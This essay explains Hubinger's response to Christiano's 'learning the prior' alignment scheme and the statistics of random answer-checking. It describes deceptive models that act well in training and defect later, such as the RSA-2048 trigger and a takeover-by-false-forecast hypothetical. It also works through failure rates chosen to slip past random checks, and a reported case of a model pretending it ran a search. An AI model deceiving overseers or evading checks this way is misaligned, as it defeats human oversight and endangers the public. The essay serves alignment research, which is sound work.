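# Evan Hubinger's "Learning the prior and generalization" and the Christiano proposal it answers

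## Generalization, inner alignment and Hubinger's 2020 survey of proposals

*Learning the prior and generalization* (2020) is a short essay on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It replies to *Learning the prior* (2020), a proposal by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano held that the proposal is valuable because the model is only ever given the kind of data it learned from. Hubinger argues that it is valuable instead because people can check any answer the model gives. Checking a random sample of answers measures how the model behaves on average.

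Very roughly, Christiano proposes using machine learning to find background assumptions that a person can reason from, so that the person can use their own judgment to apply the lessons of old data to new questions. Hubinger knew this line of thinking from working with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI, which he recounts in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). His survey of the field, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, is dated 29 May 2020. Christiano posted his proposal on 5 July, and Hubinger replied on 29 July.

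### Training data and what comes after

Machine-learning developers usually divide their examples into training data and validation data. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers fit the training data. The developers use the validation data to test the model on cases it has not seen. In deployment, people use the model for real tasks, often when nobody knows the right answer yet.

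A validation score predicts deployment performance better the more closely the validation cases resemble the deployment cases. Statisticians' exact version of this condition is that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every data point is drawn separately from the same source. The validation cases are then a fair sample of the deployment cases. If a model gives a disastrous answer 0.3% of the time, the chance that it gives none in 1,000 validation questions is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. So a developer who sees no disastrous answers in 1,000 can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, though not that it is zero.

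Out-of-distribution generalization is a model's behaviour on inputs from a different source than its training data, and there the arithmetic no longer applies. Hubinger's example, from 2020, is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. The game AI Dungeon used it as a dungeon master, the narrator who describes the scene and decides what happens when a player tries something. Players' requests look little like random web pages. GPT-3 did quite well anyway, because what it had learned was general enough to carry over. (The example shows its age, since developers now train models for many more of their eventual uses, but people keep finding uses that no training set covered.)

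Nothing in the training data guaranteed that result. For example, if three data points pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, the rule $y = 2x$ fits all of them, and so does $y = 2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. At $x = 4$, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Whatever makes the learning process pick one rule among the many that fit equally well is called its inductive bias. In neural networks this bias is roughly towards simple functions, but what counts as "simple" depends on the details of the network and its training, and Hubinger concedes in the survey that researchers do not understand these biases very well.

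On AXRP (2021), a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, Hubinger makes the same point with mazes. A model is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, and is rewarded for reaching the end. It is then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may get lost, or it may navigate expertly to either the end or the arrow. Its performance in training can't show which of the two it will seek, because the end and the arrow were always in the same place. The worrying case is a model that navigates expertly to the arrow, because its skill carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal did not.

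Filan asked why developers can't just train on the distribution they will deploy on and rely on the known mathematical bounds. Hubinger answered that the i.i.d. assumption basically doesn't hold in practice, because at the very least the date advances, and the world also changes in ways nobody anticipates. Continuing to train the model during deployment is of limited help, because the model still has to act on each new data point before anyone can correct it, and the mistakes that concern him most are irreversible.

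### Outer alignment, inner alignment and deception

The terms for what went wrong in the maze come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a model that truly pursued the training objective. They might not if the objective were, say, the satisfaction that users report. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warn that a system which maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Inner alignment is about whether the trained model in fact pursues the training objective. The arrow-seeker fails at inner alignment because, although there was nothing wrong with rewarding it for reaching the end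 of the maze, it learned a different goal.

The 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only models that run an internal search for plans that score well on some goal, which Hubinger and his co-authors call mesa-optimizers. A model that solved mazes using rules of thumb would have no inner goal that could be misaligned. In the survey, Hubinger uses the term more loosely and asks how a training procedure can guarantee that the resulting model will try to accomplish what it was trained for. This looser sense is enough to follow his exchange with Christiano.

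A developer could catch the arrow-seeker by testing it on more unusual mazes. A deceptive model is harder to catch, because it behaves well in training or testing only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues work through a toy case on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the model's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The model runs five times, and the developer can modify it only after each of the first two runs, which are the training period. If the model heads for B during training, the developer's correction makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it avoids modification and can go to B in the remaining three. A model that understood the set-up would therefore go to A until training ended.

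This requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the current run, across changes to its own parameters. The model also needs some understanding that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it has to expect that the threat of modification will eventually go away. Hubinger and his co-authors offered this as a hypothesis, supported by a thought experiment, and they separate whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. But if such a model did arise, its good behavior under observation would be very weak evidence about its goal, which is why Hubinger keeps returning to this possibility when he discusses training schemes.

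### Amplification and debate

Christiano and Hubinger both build on two older schemes for supervising models on questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone.

One is amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model, and the model is then trained to produce the same answer by itself. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person may not be able to judge reliably which is better, but she can ask one copy of the model to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the designs would be, and a third to list the risks, then weigh their answers. Each of these questions can be split further, with cost divided into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. At first the model's answers are random and don't help the person, but the model learns to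 copy her simplest answers. She can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions. The model learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats.

They tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as it did from ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. This is a good result for the training loop but little evidence about the human part, because a hand-written program did all the splitting. The whole approach depends on people being able to break up interesting real-world tasks, and Christiano and his co-authors say the experiments don't address whether people can.

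The other scheme is debate, a zero-sum game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two models see the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday, and one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end and doesn't have to come up with either point.

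Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical matter. Their theoretical result is an analogy in which an algorithm that can only do quick checks replaces the human judge. If the algorithm judges proposed solutions directly, it can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges debates between perfect players, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time, which include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Real judges make mistakes that a formal algorithm does not, so the analogy shows only what debate could achieve at its best. Their one experiment also involved no humans. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%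 when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

### Amp(M) and HCH

In the survey, Hubinger writes amplification as Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. He uses the same notation in his reply to Christiano. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, so does Amp(M), which gives M a better target to imitate.

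If this process ever settled, M would equal Amp(M), meaning the model would answer exactly as a person would who could consult that same model. Christiano calls this end point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The recursive name describes a tree in which a person answers a question after putting subquestions to other people, each of whom can do the same, without limit. If everyone consults just two others, the twentieth layer down has more than a million people. Nobody could run this, and according to Hubinger a model would reach it only with infinite data, model size and training time. HCH is useful as a description of what amplification is meant to approximate.

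Hubinger explained its appeal in the Future of Life Institute interview. If people can trust a huge tree of humans to do the right thing, nobody has to write down in advance, in the abstract, what an AI system should aim for, because the tree can work on that problem too. This leaves a hard philosophical question to an institution that nobody has ever observed, so the appeal depends heavily on whether people can trust it.

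### The survey and its four criteria

Hubinger complains in the survey that most writing on amplification, debate and similar schemes had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment, and had not compared the schemes directly. He therefore compares 11 proposals, each with a component meant to address inner alignment. Five are variants of amplification. Others include debate with tools for inspecting the models, and microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act. He warns that these are his own versions of the proposals, which their original proponents might not endorse.

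All 11 proposals in Hubinger's 2020 survey assume that advanced AI will be built with machine learning much as it existed in 2020. Many of Hubinger's colleagues at MIRI thought that AI built this way was very unlikely to be aligned. He agreed with them that inner alignment was the biggest obstacle, but was more optimistic about overcoming it.

Hubinger evaluates every proposal on the same four criteria. Two are outer and inner alignment. The other two split up the vaguer idea of competitiveness, a division he introduces in the survey. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. He includes these two criteria because a safe proposal that nobody can use doesn't help. He notes that doing nothing is also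 quite safe, but it leaves the world exposed to whatever others build.

His second entry, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, shows how the questions work. M trains to imitate Amp(M), as described above. Whenever the imitation target changes, the human also inspects M for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour, with the model's help. The inspection uses adversarial attacks and transparency tools, which are methods for seeing what goes on inside a network.

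Whether the proposal is outer aligned depends on whether HCH is aligned, since training approaches HCH in the limit. Hubinger is hopeful because HCH is a tree made up entirely of people, and the designers can control what those people do. He grants that they might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

The entry looks weakest on inner alignment. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it starts, because a model that is already deceptive may hide the signs. The overseer is always at least as strong as the models that M learned to imitate, but M itself can end up stronger than those models, for instance by finding a more compressed way of doing what they do. Even a stronger overseer might miss deception that M is hiding. The overseer could instead check for a simpler property that rules deception out. Hubinger suggests myopia, in which the model picks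 its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and not by the output's consequences. In his next entry, he drops the periodic inspections and trains the model directly to satisfy the overseer. That could prevent deception from ever arising, but it risks producing models that have only learned to pass the overseer's checks.

For training competitiveness, he guesses that imitating human language will be efficient enough for tasks like general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. The models may also turn out to be too opaque to ever pass inspection. Performance competitiveness again depends on HCH. The tree can do whatever is asked of it if people can always split a task they can't do into easier ones, but not if some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. So two of the four answers depend on the abilities and intentions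 of a hypothetical tree of people, and a third on how good transparency tools become. Hubinger is open about this, and the survey is more useful for showing what each proposal needs than for ranking them.

Hubinger's survey does not cover learning the prior, because Christiano posted the proposal about five weeks after the survey's date. A later note in the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists "Imitative Generalization" among the proposals that came out too late to be included. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) uses that name for a simplified version of Christiano's scheme. The note refers readers to Imitative Generalization but does not rate it on any of the four criteria.

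## How Christiano's "learning the prior" works

### What is wrong with a network's own prior

A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence. A neural network's inductive bias plays the same role. Christiano calls this prior "somewhat strange" because it depends on exactly how developers train the network. They may get the model with the smallest parameters or the one the algorithm finds most easily. Neither model is close to what a sensible person would believe after studying the same data.

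One result is that networks need more data than they should. Christiano also thinks the strange prior is a safety problem, mainly for questions whose answers people can't check. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 explainer written for the alignment training programme SERI MATS, traces his worries to networks' bias towards simple functions.

Suppose a model has learned to predict what Alice will say next, and people want to know what she is thinking. They can check the predictions against her words, but they have nothing to check a report of her thoughts against. The model could either describe what it has learned about Alice's mind in plain language or work out which answer will look best to its trainers. Christiano suspects that the second is simpler, because the model already predicts what people say and do and can predict its trainers' approval in the same way. If the two policies do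 equally well in training, a bias towards simplicity may favour answers that merely look right.

He also worries that training could produce an agent with a goal of its own. A system that reasons about what the world is probably like has a better prior than the network it is part of, so a search for whatever predicts well may find such a system. Many different goals would give it a reason to be deceptive. On AXRP, Beth Barnes, who worked on the scheme with Christiano at OpenAI, adds that mistakes in the training data make this worse, because an agent that reasons about the training process can reproduce the mistakes and score higher than an honest model of the world, which gets the mislabelled examples "wrong".

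Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but he preferred giving the system a better prior from the start, one that comes from people, to working around a bad one.

### From human forecasts to background models

In Christiano's running example, D is a set of forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and D\* is a set of questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The ordinary approach is to fit a model to D, run it on D\*, and hope that the network's inductive bias makes it generalize correctly from the past to the future.

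If both sets are small, nobody needs machine learning, because a person can read all of D, learn what they can from it, and forecast the answer to each question in D\*.

If D\* is too large for that but D is still small, the developers can pay people who have studied D to forecast a random sample of the questions in D\*. They then train a model, f, to predict those forecasts, and use f for the rest of D\*. This way, people apply what they learned from the past data to the new questions, and f only extends their forecasts from the sample to the remaining questions. A commenter, ESRogs, asked whether this just moves the problem back a step, since f still has a strange prior. Christiano replied that neural networks are fine when developers can draw as many samples as they want from the same source as the questions f will be used on. Hubinger goes on to examine this claim.

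The problem is hard when D contains billions of examples and a person has time to read only a few pages. For this case, Christiano introduces a background model, Z, a short text that a person takes as given while answering questions. Z might contain methods for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions and estimates of various quantities. A computer searches for the Z that works best on D, so people don't have to learn from D themselves. They only have to judge how believable Z is and answer one question at a time as if Z were true.

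### The objective

The search looks for the background model with the highest score:

$$Z^* = \underset{Z}{\arg\max}\;\Big[\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question in D and $y$ is its known answer. $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing D. $f(y \mid x, Z)$ is the model's estimate of the probability a person would give to $y$ if they assumed Z was true. Z scores well if it is plausible before seeing D and if people relying on it would have expected the known answers in D.

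This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to the prior probability of Z times the probability of each answer given Z, provided that, once Z is fixed, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Z\* is therefore the background model a person would think most probable if they could update on all of D. The computer adds up the terms over billions of examples, and people supply judgments that are small enough for them to make.

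In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes sets out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for Z are, and a model learns to predict their judgments. Comparing two texts is easier than putting a probability on one, so Barnes would ask for comparisons.
2. People take a candidate Z as given and judge how likely an answer is to be right. Another model, f in Christiano's notation, learns to predict these judgments.
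3. A search changes Z to raise the score. As Z changes, people judge the new candidates too, so that both models stay accurate on the texts that the search has reached.
4. People use the winning text, Z\*, to answer questions from D\*. A model learns to imitate them and can then answer the rest.

Barnes describes a separate model for the last step, while Christiano trains a single f on questions from both D and D\*. In both versions, the developers use the true answers in D only to score Z during the search, and never fit f to them.

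Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what would stop f from storing facts about the world in its own parameters, where nobody could read them. Christiano answered that this would not help f, because its target is what a person would say given Z. If people with a poor guidebook would call a certain husky a malamute, the best prediction for f is "malamute". A lesson from D can improve the score only if it is written into Z, where it changes what people say. Z in turn stays readable because its only use is to help a person answer. If the developers instead fit f to the true answers, f could learn everything by itself and Z could be blank, which would amount to ordinary training.

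The researcher Richard Ngo asked how the scheme differs from rewarding a model for correct predictions and penalizing it when its explanations seem suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in Ngo's version forces the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. In the scheme she describes, people must predict from Z, so an explanation that doesn't help them predict gets a low score.

It is somewhat unclear whether Z\* is a single best guess. Christiano wants Z to be able to express uncertainty, for example that R0, the average number of people each infected person infects, is between 2 and 3. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in Z depart from what people initially believed. Barnes also says on AXRP that the aim is to find the best distribution over hypotheses. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that the procedures as written can't easily produce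 anything other than the single most probable Z. The example below uses that simpler reading.

### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, labellers label photos of dogs by breed. They are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds, and they have no guidebooks. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D\* are on grass. Z is a set of instructions for the labellers.

One candidate is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half has a lot of white pixels. Both rules fit D. A network's prior may not favour the first, but people's priors do, because even someone who has never heard of huskies expects to recognise a breed by how the dog looks.

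The numbers in this table are invented. They cover only the husky photos in D, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Rule | Prior (log) | Husky photos in D | Probability given to each correct label | Sum over photos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 0.01 (−4.6) | 10 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| White pixels below | 0.00001 (−11.5) | 10 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −12.6 |
| Wolf-like dog | 0.01 (−4.6) | 100 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
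| White pixels below | 0.00001 (−11.5) | 100 | 0.99 | −1.0 | −12.5 |

With 10 photos, the two rules explain the data equally well, so the dog rule wins because it has the higher prior. When the labellers come to a husky on grass, they follow the dog rule and call it a husky, and the final model learns to do the same.

Suppose there are 100 photos and the pixel rule also predicts their labels better. Labellers who follow it give 0.99 to the correct label, because it is easy to tell whether the ground is white. Those who follow the dog rule stay at 0.9, because other breeds look like wolves too. Each photo now favours the pixel rule by $\log(0.99/0.9)$, or about 0.095. The total outweighs the prior by the 73rd photo, so the pixel rule wins with 100. Labellers who assume the pixel rule have to say that the husky on grass is not a husky, and the final model copies their mistake.

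So the human prior gives sensible rules a fixed advantage over silly ones, which a lot of evidence can overcome. A prior should work this way, because people's first impressions can be wrong. But all the photos here share the same coincidence, so each additional photo counts in favour of the pixel rule without testing it.

A better candidate could still beat both rules. Suppose that a fuller description, covering the husky's ears, tail and coat, has a prior of 0.0001 and lets the labellers give 0.99 to each correct label. It scores about −10.2 on the 100 photos and labels the husky on grass correctly. But if the search is too weak to find this description, a silly rule can still be the highest-scoring candidate found, even with a sensible human prior.

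Barnes grants that nobody would label dogs this way, since the labellers could just study D or get a guidebook. The scheme is for cases where the pattern is too complicated for people to pick up from a few examples. She has in mind supervising models that have learned more than people know. In that case, D is the set of questions that people can already answer, and D\* is the set that they care about. A model trained only on D might keep giving human-like answers to the questions in D\* even where it has learned enough to give better ones.

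### A library nobody can read

When Z is only a few pages of background, the forecasts are only human-level, and in a weak sense. Christiano notes that they would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D. To improve them, he lets Z grow into something like a full library of facts and rules of thumb.

People can't read all of Z, so they consult it through amplification or debate. For instance, two models could debate what to predict about $x$, assuming everything in Z is true. Each would cite the short passages that help its case, and the judge would need to understand almost nothing else in Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers could be better than any unaided person's, but a person would still use their own judgment to get from the background to the answer.

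On AXRP, Barnes explains why debate needs such a library. Suppose one debater says a physics problem is easier to solve by considering energy, and the other prefers to consider forces. The one who is right may have no argument except that the method worked on many past problems. To settle this within the debate, they would have to go back over the training data, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up. Learning the prior instead goes through the data once and puts the lessons into Z, where debaters can look them up later.

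The library might be trillions of words long, too long to store or search, so Christiano proposes having another model, Mz, produce parts of it on demand. In the simplest version, Mz takes a number $i$ and returns the $i$th word of Z. He doubts that plain text would work and is more hopeful about a tree, in which Mz explains a complicated item in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of still simpler ones, until a person can read the result. Mz then only has to do one step of the explanation at a time.

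That still leaves the problem of how to search over libraries. Christiano proposes giving Mz a second input, $z$, a compact list of numbers that determines which library it produces. The developers train Mz, by amplification, to imitate how people with a lot of help would come up with hypotheses. They also train f and the model of the prior to work with $z$, again by amplification or debate. The search then adjusts $z$ to maximize

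$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, z).$$

The winning list, $z^*$, means nothing to a person by itself. The readable background model exists only as whatever Mz produces from it.

The helper models are neural networks too, and another commenter, jon\_crescent, worried that they would have to generalize from D to D\* after all. Christiano replied that developers should train the helpers on both sets or use separate models for each, and should never train a helper on D and then run it on D\*.

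### Finding Z and competing with ordinary training

Christiano's main practical doubt is whether finding Z\* and training f can be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly to D, which the scheme needs to be competitive. He thought it looked harder. Finding a good Z may be much harder than learning f. Training an f that works for different background models may also be harder than training one that just answers questions, and doing both together could cause further problems.

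Ordinary training is efficient because developers can calculate which way to change each parameter to improve the fit. Barnes points out that they can't do this for a long string of text. She and Christiano suggest having people propose hypotheses or changes to Z, training a model to imitate them, and using that model to guide the search. For Christiano, this depends on the imitation being easy to learn compared with the rest of the training, and on the ideas people would come up with being easier to search through than all neural networks. He found both quite plausible. It also helps that f only has to be accurate for texts close to the current Z.

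Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that words may not convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Labellers can at least look at pictures of dogs, but it is much less clear how to write instructions that would let a person predict how a protein folds. She suggests letting Z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as that a certain neuron detects dog ears. Even a blind labeller could then use the ear, tail and fur detectors instead of calculating anything from raw pixels. The notes could be wrong, though. Someone might label the snow detector as a husky detector, and the mislabelled detector would do just as well on D. People would have to notice that it doesn't depend on the ear, tail or fur detectors, and give that Z a low prior.

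A related difficulty is that Z could be an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. This Z would score very well on D, but people would again be trusting the network's generalization on D\*. Barnes explains on AXRP that the human prior has to give this Z a low enough probability that it scores worse overall than any Z that makes some of the network's knowledge explicit. She thought this was "sort of doable" but very confusing, and said they didn't yet have an idea that seemed likely to work.

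Christiano was more hopeful, though he did not think he had made a convincing case that the scheme was feasible. He was relatively optimistic that researchers could solve the machine-learning problems unless they turned out to be impossible. But a technical problem could still make the scheme uncompetitive, or the scheme might fail for "fundamental philosophical reasons". With a large Z, amplification and debate also have to do more than before, because they must produce sound priors as well as correct answers. He did not yet know whether they would work at all.

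## Hubinger's argument for random checks

### What i.i.d. data would guarantee

Christiano claims that in his scheme, f only answers questions from the same source as its training questions. Hubinger first describes what developers would gain if that were true. With i.i.d. data and unlimited training, they would get the behaviour they trained for. With limited training, they could still bound the risk of catastrophe by counting catastrophes in validation. Outside the training distribution, they have neither guarantee and must rely on the network's inductive bias.

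He then qualifies this, because a network relies on its bias even when the data are i.i.d. Suppose a language model is trained on a million sentences and then given a new one. The million sentences could have come from the ordinary web or from an otherwise identical source that never produces the new one, and there is no way to tell which from those sentences alone. If the model gives the new sentence a sensible probability, it does so because its prior favoured the ordinary source. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data.

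Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, asked in the comments why this matters for safety. He argued that if a network's prior were that bad, the model would do badly in validation and nobody would deploy it. Hubinger replied that he was worried about a malign prior, one that favours models with harmful goals of their own, which could cause trouble even with i.i.d. data. Shah's point seems right for ordinary incompetence, since a validation score measures performance whatever its source, but it doesn't address a model that deliberately does well in validation.

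### The RSA-2048 trigger

Deceptive models also make Hubinger doubt that the data can ever really be i.i.d. Developers use some data points for training and others for deployment. A deceptive model advances its real goal only through its behaviour in deployment, so it has a reason to look for any sign of whether it is in training or deployment.

Christiano's example of such a sign uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had found the primes when he wrote. In the example, a model would behave well until it saw the two factors, and badly from then on. It could recognize them with a single multiplication, but the trainers couldn't include them in a training question because they wouldn't know them. Even if the trainers drew all their training and validation questions at random from the questions people are asking today, the model would pass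 every one. Once someone published the factors, the failure rate would go from zero to 100%, although the developers had calculated that it was below 0.3%.

The trigger could be something much more ordinary, such as the year being 2030. A model that reads recent text can work out roughly what year it is.

### Checking answers against a person who has Z

Hubinger still thinks that learning the prior reduces how much people have to rely on a network's generalization. He thinks the approach is special because it is verifiable. People can check any answer from f by asking a person with access to Z the same question. They don't have to wait to see whether a forecast comes true, because they compare it with what a person would forecast given Z.

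A check therefore tests only whether f follows Z. If Z is wrong, the person and the model will make the same mistakes. In the husky example, once the search has settled on the white-pixel rule, every check will confirm that a husky on grass is not a husky.

Hubinger contrasts this with imitative amplification, in which M learns to copy Amp(M), a person who can consult M. People could in principle check M's answers to questions outside the training data against those of HCH, the limitless tree of people, but nobody can compute HCH. They can compute Amp(M), but M helps produce Amp(M)'s answers. If M has a systematic fault, the copies of M that the person consults may share it, so agreement between M and Amp(M) is weak evidence that either is right.

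The contrast is clearest when Z is a few pages that a person can read unaided. When Z is a huge library, Hubinger lets the person consult it through whatever method the scheme already uses, such as amplification or debate, so models also take part in the checking. He argues that checking is no harder than answering, because the person can always produce their own answer and measure how far the model's is from it. Checking may be much easier if the person can directly judge how likely they would have been to give the model's answer.

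To compete with ordinary training, though, the scheme needs verifiable answers to all the questions people care about. Hubinger calls this "a pretty tall order", because it requires a procedure that can justify any piece of knowledge from human knowledge and reasoning alone. Amplification and debate also need such a procedure, so the requirement isn't new.

### What the checks can measure

If people choose at random which answers to check, the checked answers are a fair sample of all the answers, including those to questions unlike anything in training. As with validation data, 1,000 checks without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a rate just under 0.3% would mean about 300 failures in 100,000 answers. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000, the checkers would need about 300,000 checks without a failure, which is three times the number of answers.

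Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, raised a version of this problem in the comments on Christiano's post. People check a model on N answers and then deploy it on 10N more, all from the same pool of questions. The model can't tell which answers they will check, so it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. Its chance of passing all the checks is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%,$$

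and its chance of at least one catastrophic answer in deployment is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

Here the data really are i.i.d. and the checks work perfectly, but the model will probably still cause a catastrophe.

A model with a more carefully chosen failure rate could do even better. In earlier research at OpenAI, Hubinger had worked out the policy that gives a model the best chance of passing the checks and then misbehaving at least once in deployment. With $n$ checked answers and $m$ deployed ones, a model that follows this policy and passes the checks has a probability of $m/(m+n)$ of misbehaving in deployment. In Kokotajlo's case that is about 91%, and the model would still pass the checks about 79% of the time. The probability is low only if people check far more answers than they use.

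Christiano agreed that his scheme only bounds average quality, and that something else has to deal with failures too rare to show up in training. But he replied that without the scheme "you weren't even in the game", because nobody could tell whether a given behaviour was good or bad.

Checks that continue during deployment are more useful against a trigger than checks that end before it. Suppose every answer turns bad once the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and people check 1% of answers at random. On average they will catch the change at the 100th bad answer, with about a 5% chance that it takes more than 300. Checks that ended before deployment would have missed the change. However, if the model gives only one bad answer, on an important question, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks it. Even if someone does, the check helps only if it happens before anyone acts on the answer.

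### Is verifiability just i.i.d. sampling?

Shah argued that verifiability has all the weaknesses of i.i.d. data and some others. He said checks don't work if the model can predict which answers people will check, or if its answers change over time. People's answers might also depend on background conditions such as hunger. Hubinger accepted the point about prediction but didn't think true randomness would be hard to get. He said the idea is to reject any answer whose supporting reasoning depends on time or hunger.

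Shah then gave an example in which D is the number of new COVID cases on each of the last 14 days, and the task is to forecast the next 14. The winning background model Z\* is a formula that predicts $e^{0.1d}$ new cases $d$ days after 17 February. A model is trained to copy the forecasts that people make with the formula. But it actually learns to use the formula as long as nobody has factored RSA-2048, and otherwise to forecast a billion cases, so that everyone hides at home and it can take over the world. Shah asked how verifiability would help, unless people could look inside the model and see that its answers depend on RSA-2048.

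Hubinger replied that people don't need to look inside the model, because they check its forecasts at random. For day 60, for example, the formula gives about 400 cases, so anyone who checks a forecast of a billion against Z\* will reject it. He added that a deceptive model has much more freedom if it knows that people will trust its answers because the data seem i.i.d. than if it knows they will check at random. This answer is reasonable if the model's plan requires many bad forecasts, but a random check probably won't stop the plan if one bad forecast is enough to empty the streets.

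Shah asked how this differs from testing on a validation set, which is already standard practice. Hubinger said that developers get verifiability just by deciding at random, for each new question, whether to collect a trusted answer or use the model's. The checks still work even if the training data is detectably different from the deployment data. Shah still saw this as "make i.i.d. samples and apply the i.i.d. theorem", with the samples taken from the deployment data, and he didn't want new jargon for it.

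Shah is right that random checks give the usual statistical guarantee for random samples. Learning the prior adds a source of answers to check against. Developers normally validate a model on examples with known answers, but the questions in D\* have none. A person with Z can answer as many of them as the developers can afford, including questions that come up after training.

The two did agree that matching the training data to the validation data serves capability, because it helps the model score well in validation. They also agreed that matching the validation data to the deployment data serves safety, because it lets people rely on that score. So developers can accept a gap between training and deployment data, as long as the model does well enough on the answers they check and those answers are representative of the ones they use.

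Hubinger and Shah did not settle whether the checker may look at the model's answer first. Hubinger wanted to allow this. If the model's justification convinces the checker that a person with Z would have given the same answer, he considers that as good as getting the person's answer. Shah objected that this seems to assume that whatever a human is convinced of is true. Hubinger shared this concern but pointed out that debate already relies on the same assumption. He suggested training f through debates about what a person would say with access to all of Z, and then running full debates on a random sample of questions in deployment.

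The bound on the rate of bad answers depends heavily on the assumption that checkers recognize them. If checkers wrongly accept half of all bad answers, 1,000 checks without a failure give a bound of about 0.6% instead of 0.3%, though more checks can lower it. If the model has learned to justify its bad answers so well that checkers accept all of them, no number of checks gives any bound.

### Models that recognise tests

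*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the premise that the validation data match the deployment data. The researchers compared three kinds of transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2: real ChatGPT conversations, standard tests of alignment and ability, and replays, in which the model wrote a new reply to the opening part of a real conversation. They then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests. The copies identified 98.9–100% of the standard test transcripts, depending on the kind of test, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. They labelled replays as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

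A model that behaved well only in tests could easily recognise the standard ones. It would find Hubinger's random checks much harder to recognise, because their questions are sampled from real use. The checks also come after the model has answered, so nothing in the question marks it as a test, and the model would have to predict the random draw to behave well only when checked.

Tests on samples of real use can still mispredict a model's behavior if the test environment differs from the real one. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted from replays that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They also warn that a sample of a million conversations would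 probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Kokotajlo's example has the same proportions, which give about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

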